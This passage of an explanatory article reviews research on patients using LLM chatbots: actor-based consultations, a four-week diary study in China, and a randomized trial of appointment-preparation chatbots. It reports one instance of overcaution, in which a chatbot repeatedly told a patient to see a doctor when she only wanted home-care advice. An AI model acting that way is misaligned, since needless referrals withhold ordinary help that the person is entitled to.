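The sample consultation also shows how an actor makes a consultation easier for a chatbot. The actor's first message gave only the patient's age and sex and mentioned chest pain that had got worse in the past week. DeepSeek replied with eight groups of questions. The actor answered most of them in a single message, describing a heavy pressure in the left chest, pain in the left arm, attacks lasting 20 minutes and a brother with heart disease.

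Few people in pain would reply as thoroughly as the actor did. Most people who tried an early version of Google's Wayfinding AI gave less thorough replies, even though they were asking about their own health. The actor could also readily answer most questions, while a real patient may never have noticed whether the pain comes on at rest.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with Oxford participants but in 94.0% of its consultations with trained actors, almost the same as the 94.7% it scored when given the full Oxford scenarios. These results are consistent with trained actors leaving out very little of what matters, although the cases were different and two illnesses are a narrow test.

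The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can take a useful history from someone who cooperates fully. It doesn't show what patients would do with the advice, because the researchers scored only the advice itself. In the sample consultation, the advice to seek care immediately came after a list of possible diagnoses and five suggested tests, where a frightened patient could easily miss it.

### What patients ask over several weeks

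People use chatbots for more than naming a condition and choosing a level of care. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their LLM use and doctor visits. The patients' conditions ranged from a perforated eardrum to breast cancer. Of their 587 entries about seeking advice, 478 (81%) involved only an LLM.

Before appointments, patients used LLMs to decide whether a symptom needed attention and to prepare what they would say. Eighteen of the 25 said an LLM had helped them describe their symptoms accurately. One woman learned from a chatbot what an ear infection typically feels and sounds like. When her doctor asked whether she was sure about a popping sound, she said yes, and the doctor examined her again and confirmed the infection.

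The Oxford trial could not capture this kind of elicitation, in which the chatbot helped the patient give information to a doctor. But Cao and colleagues warn that a chatbot with a mistaken theory could lead patients to emphasise irrelevant details and leave out important ones, which would mislead the doctor too.

After appointments, patients asked what their test reports meant, how many eye drops to use, and whether their recovery was normal. Twenty-four asked about diet, and 14 asked which hospital or department to visit. A woman with thyroid cancer had an LLM compare three kinds of surgery before she chose one. Many of these questions came after a doctor had made a diagnosis, so the patient needed an explanation more than a judgment about what was wrong.

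Patients also wanted reassurance, which came up in more than half of the diary entries. Reassurance may be harmless when someone is waiting for a routine operation, but dangerous when a new symptom needs urgent care. Too much caution was also a problem. The woman with the ear condition complained that when she wanted advice on looking after herself at home, the chatbot "kept telling me to see a doctor right away".

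People who use a chatbot for weeks have more chances to correct mistakes than they would in a single conversation. Some patients compared several LLMs, and one checked with her doctor after an LLM advised her to limit a treatment the doctor had recommended. Another patient found that an LLM did not retain what she had asked the day before and contradicted its earlier advice.

The diaries can't show how often the advice was right or whether anyone's health improved. The patients were also an unusual group. Twenty-one were women, their average age was 25, nearly all had a degree, and all had used LLMs for health or well-being before. Many had only a few minutes with a doctor at a crowded hospital, so they may have relied on chatbots more than patients elsewhere would.

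#### Preparing for an appointment

The evidence on preparing for appointments is stronger. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to different chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was a simple health chatbot. The others gathered some background, explained what to expect and helped the user list questions for the doctor. They differed from one another mainly in the length of their replies. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 American adults.

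Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% felt prepared after using a structured chatbot, compared with 57.0% after using the simple one. For confidence about what to ask, the figures were 81.4% and 67.1%. Both chatbots used the same underlying model, so the difference must come from their instructions. This supports the view that better design can help real patients even without a better model.

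Even so, people left about 42% of the conversations before finishing the preparation, and the rate was similar for both kinds of chatbot. They had real appointments coming up, so caring about the outcome does not guarantee that people will finish a long conversation.

Patients' ratings of how prepared they felt also don't establish that they were well prepared, because those ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the simple ones. Tan and colleagues did not include a group that prepared with a search engine or without any tool, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than either. The study also didn't test advice on whether to see a doctor, since the participants already planned to.
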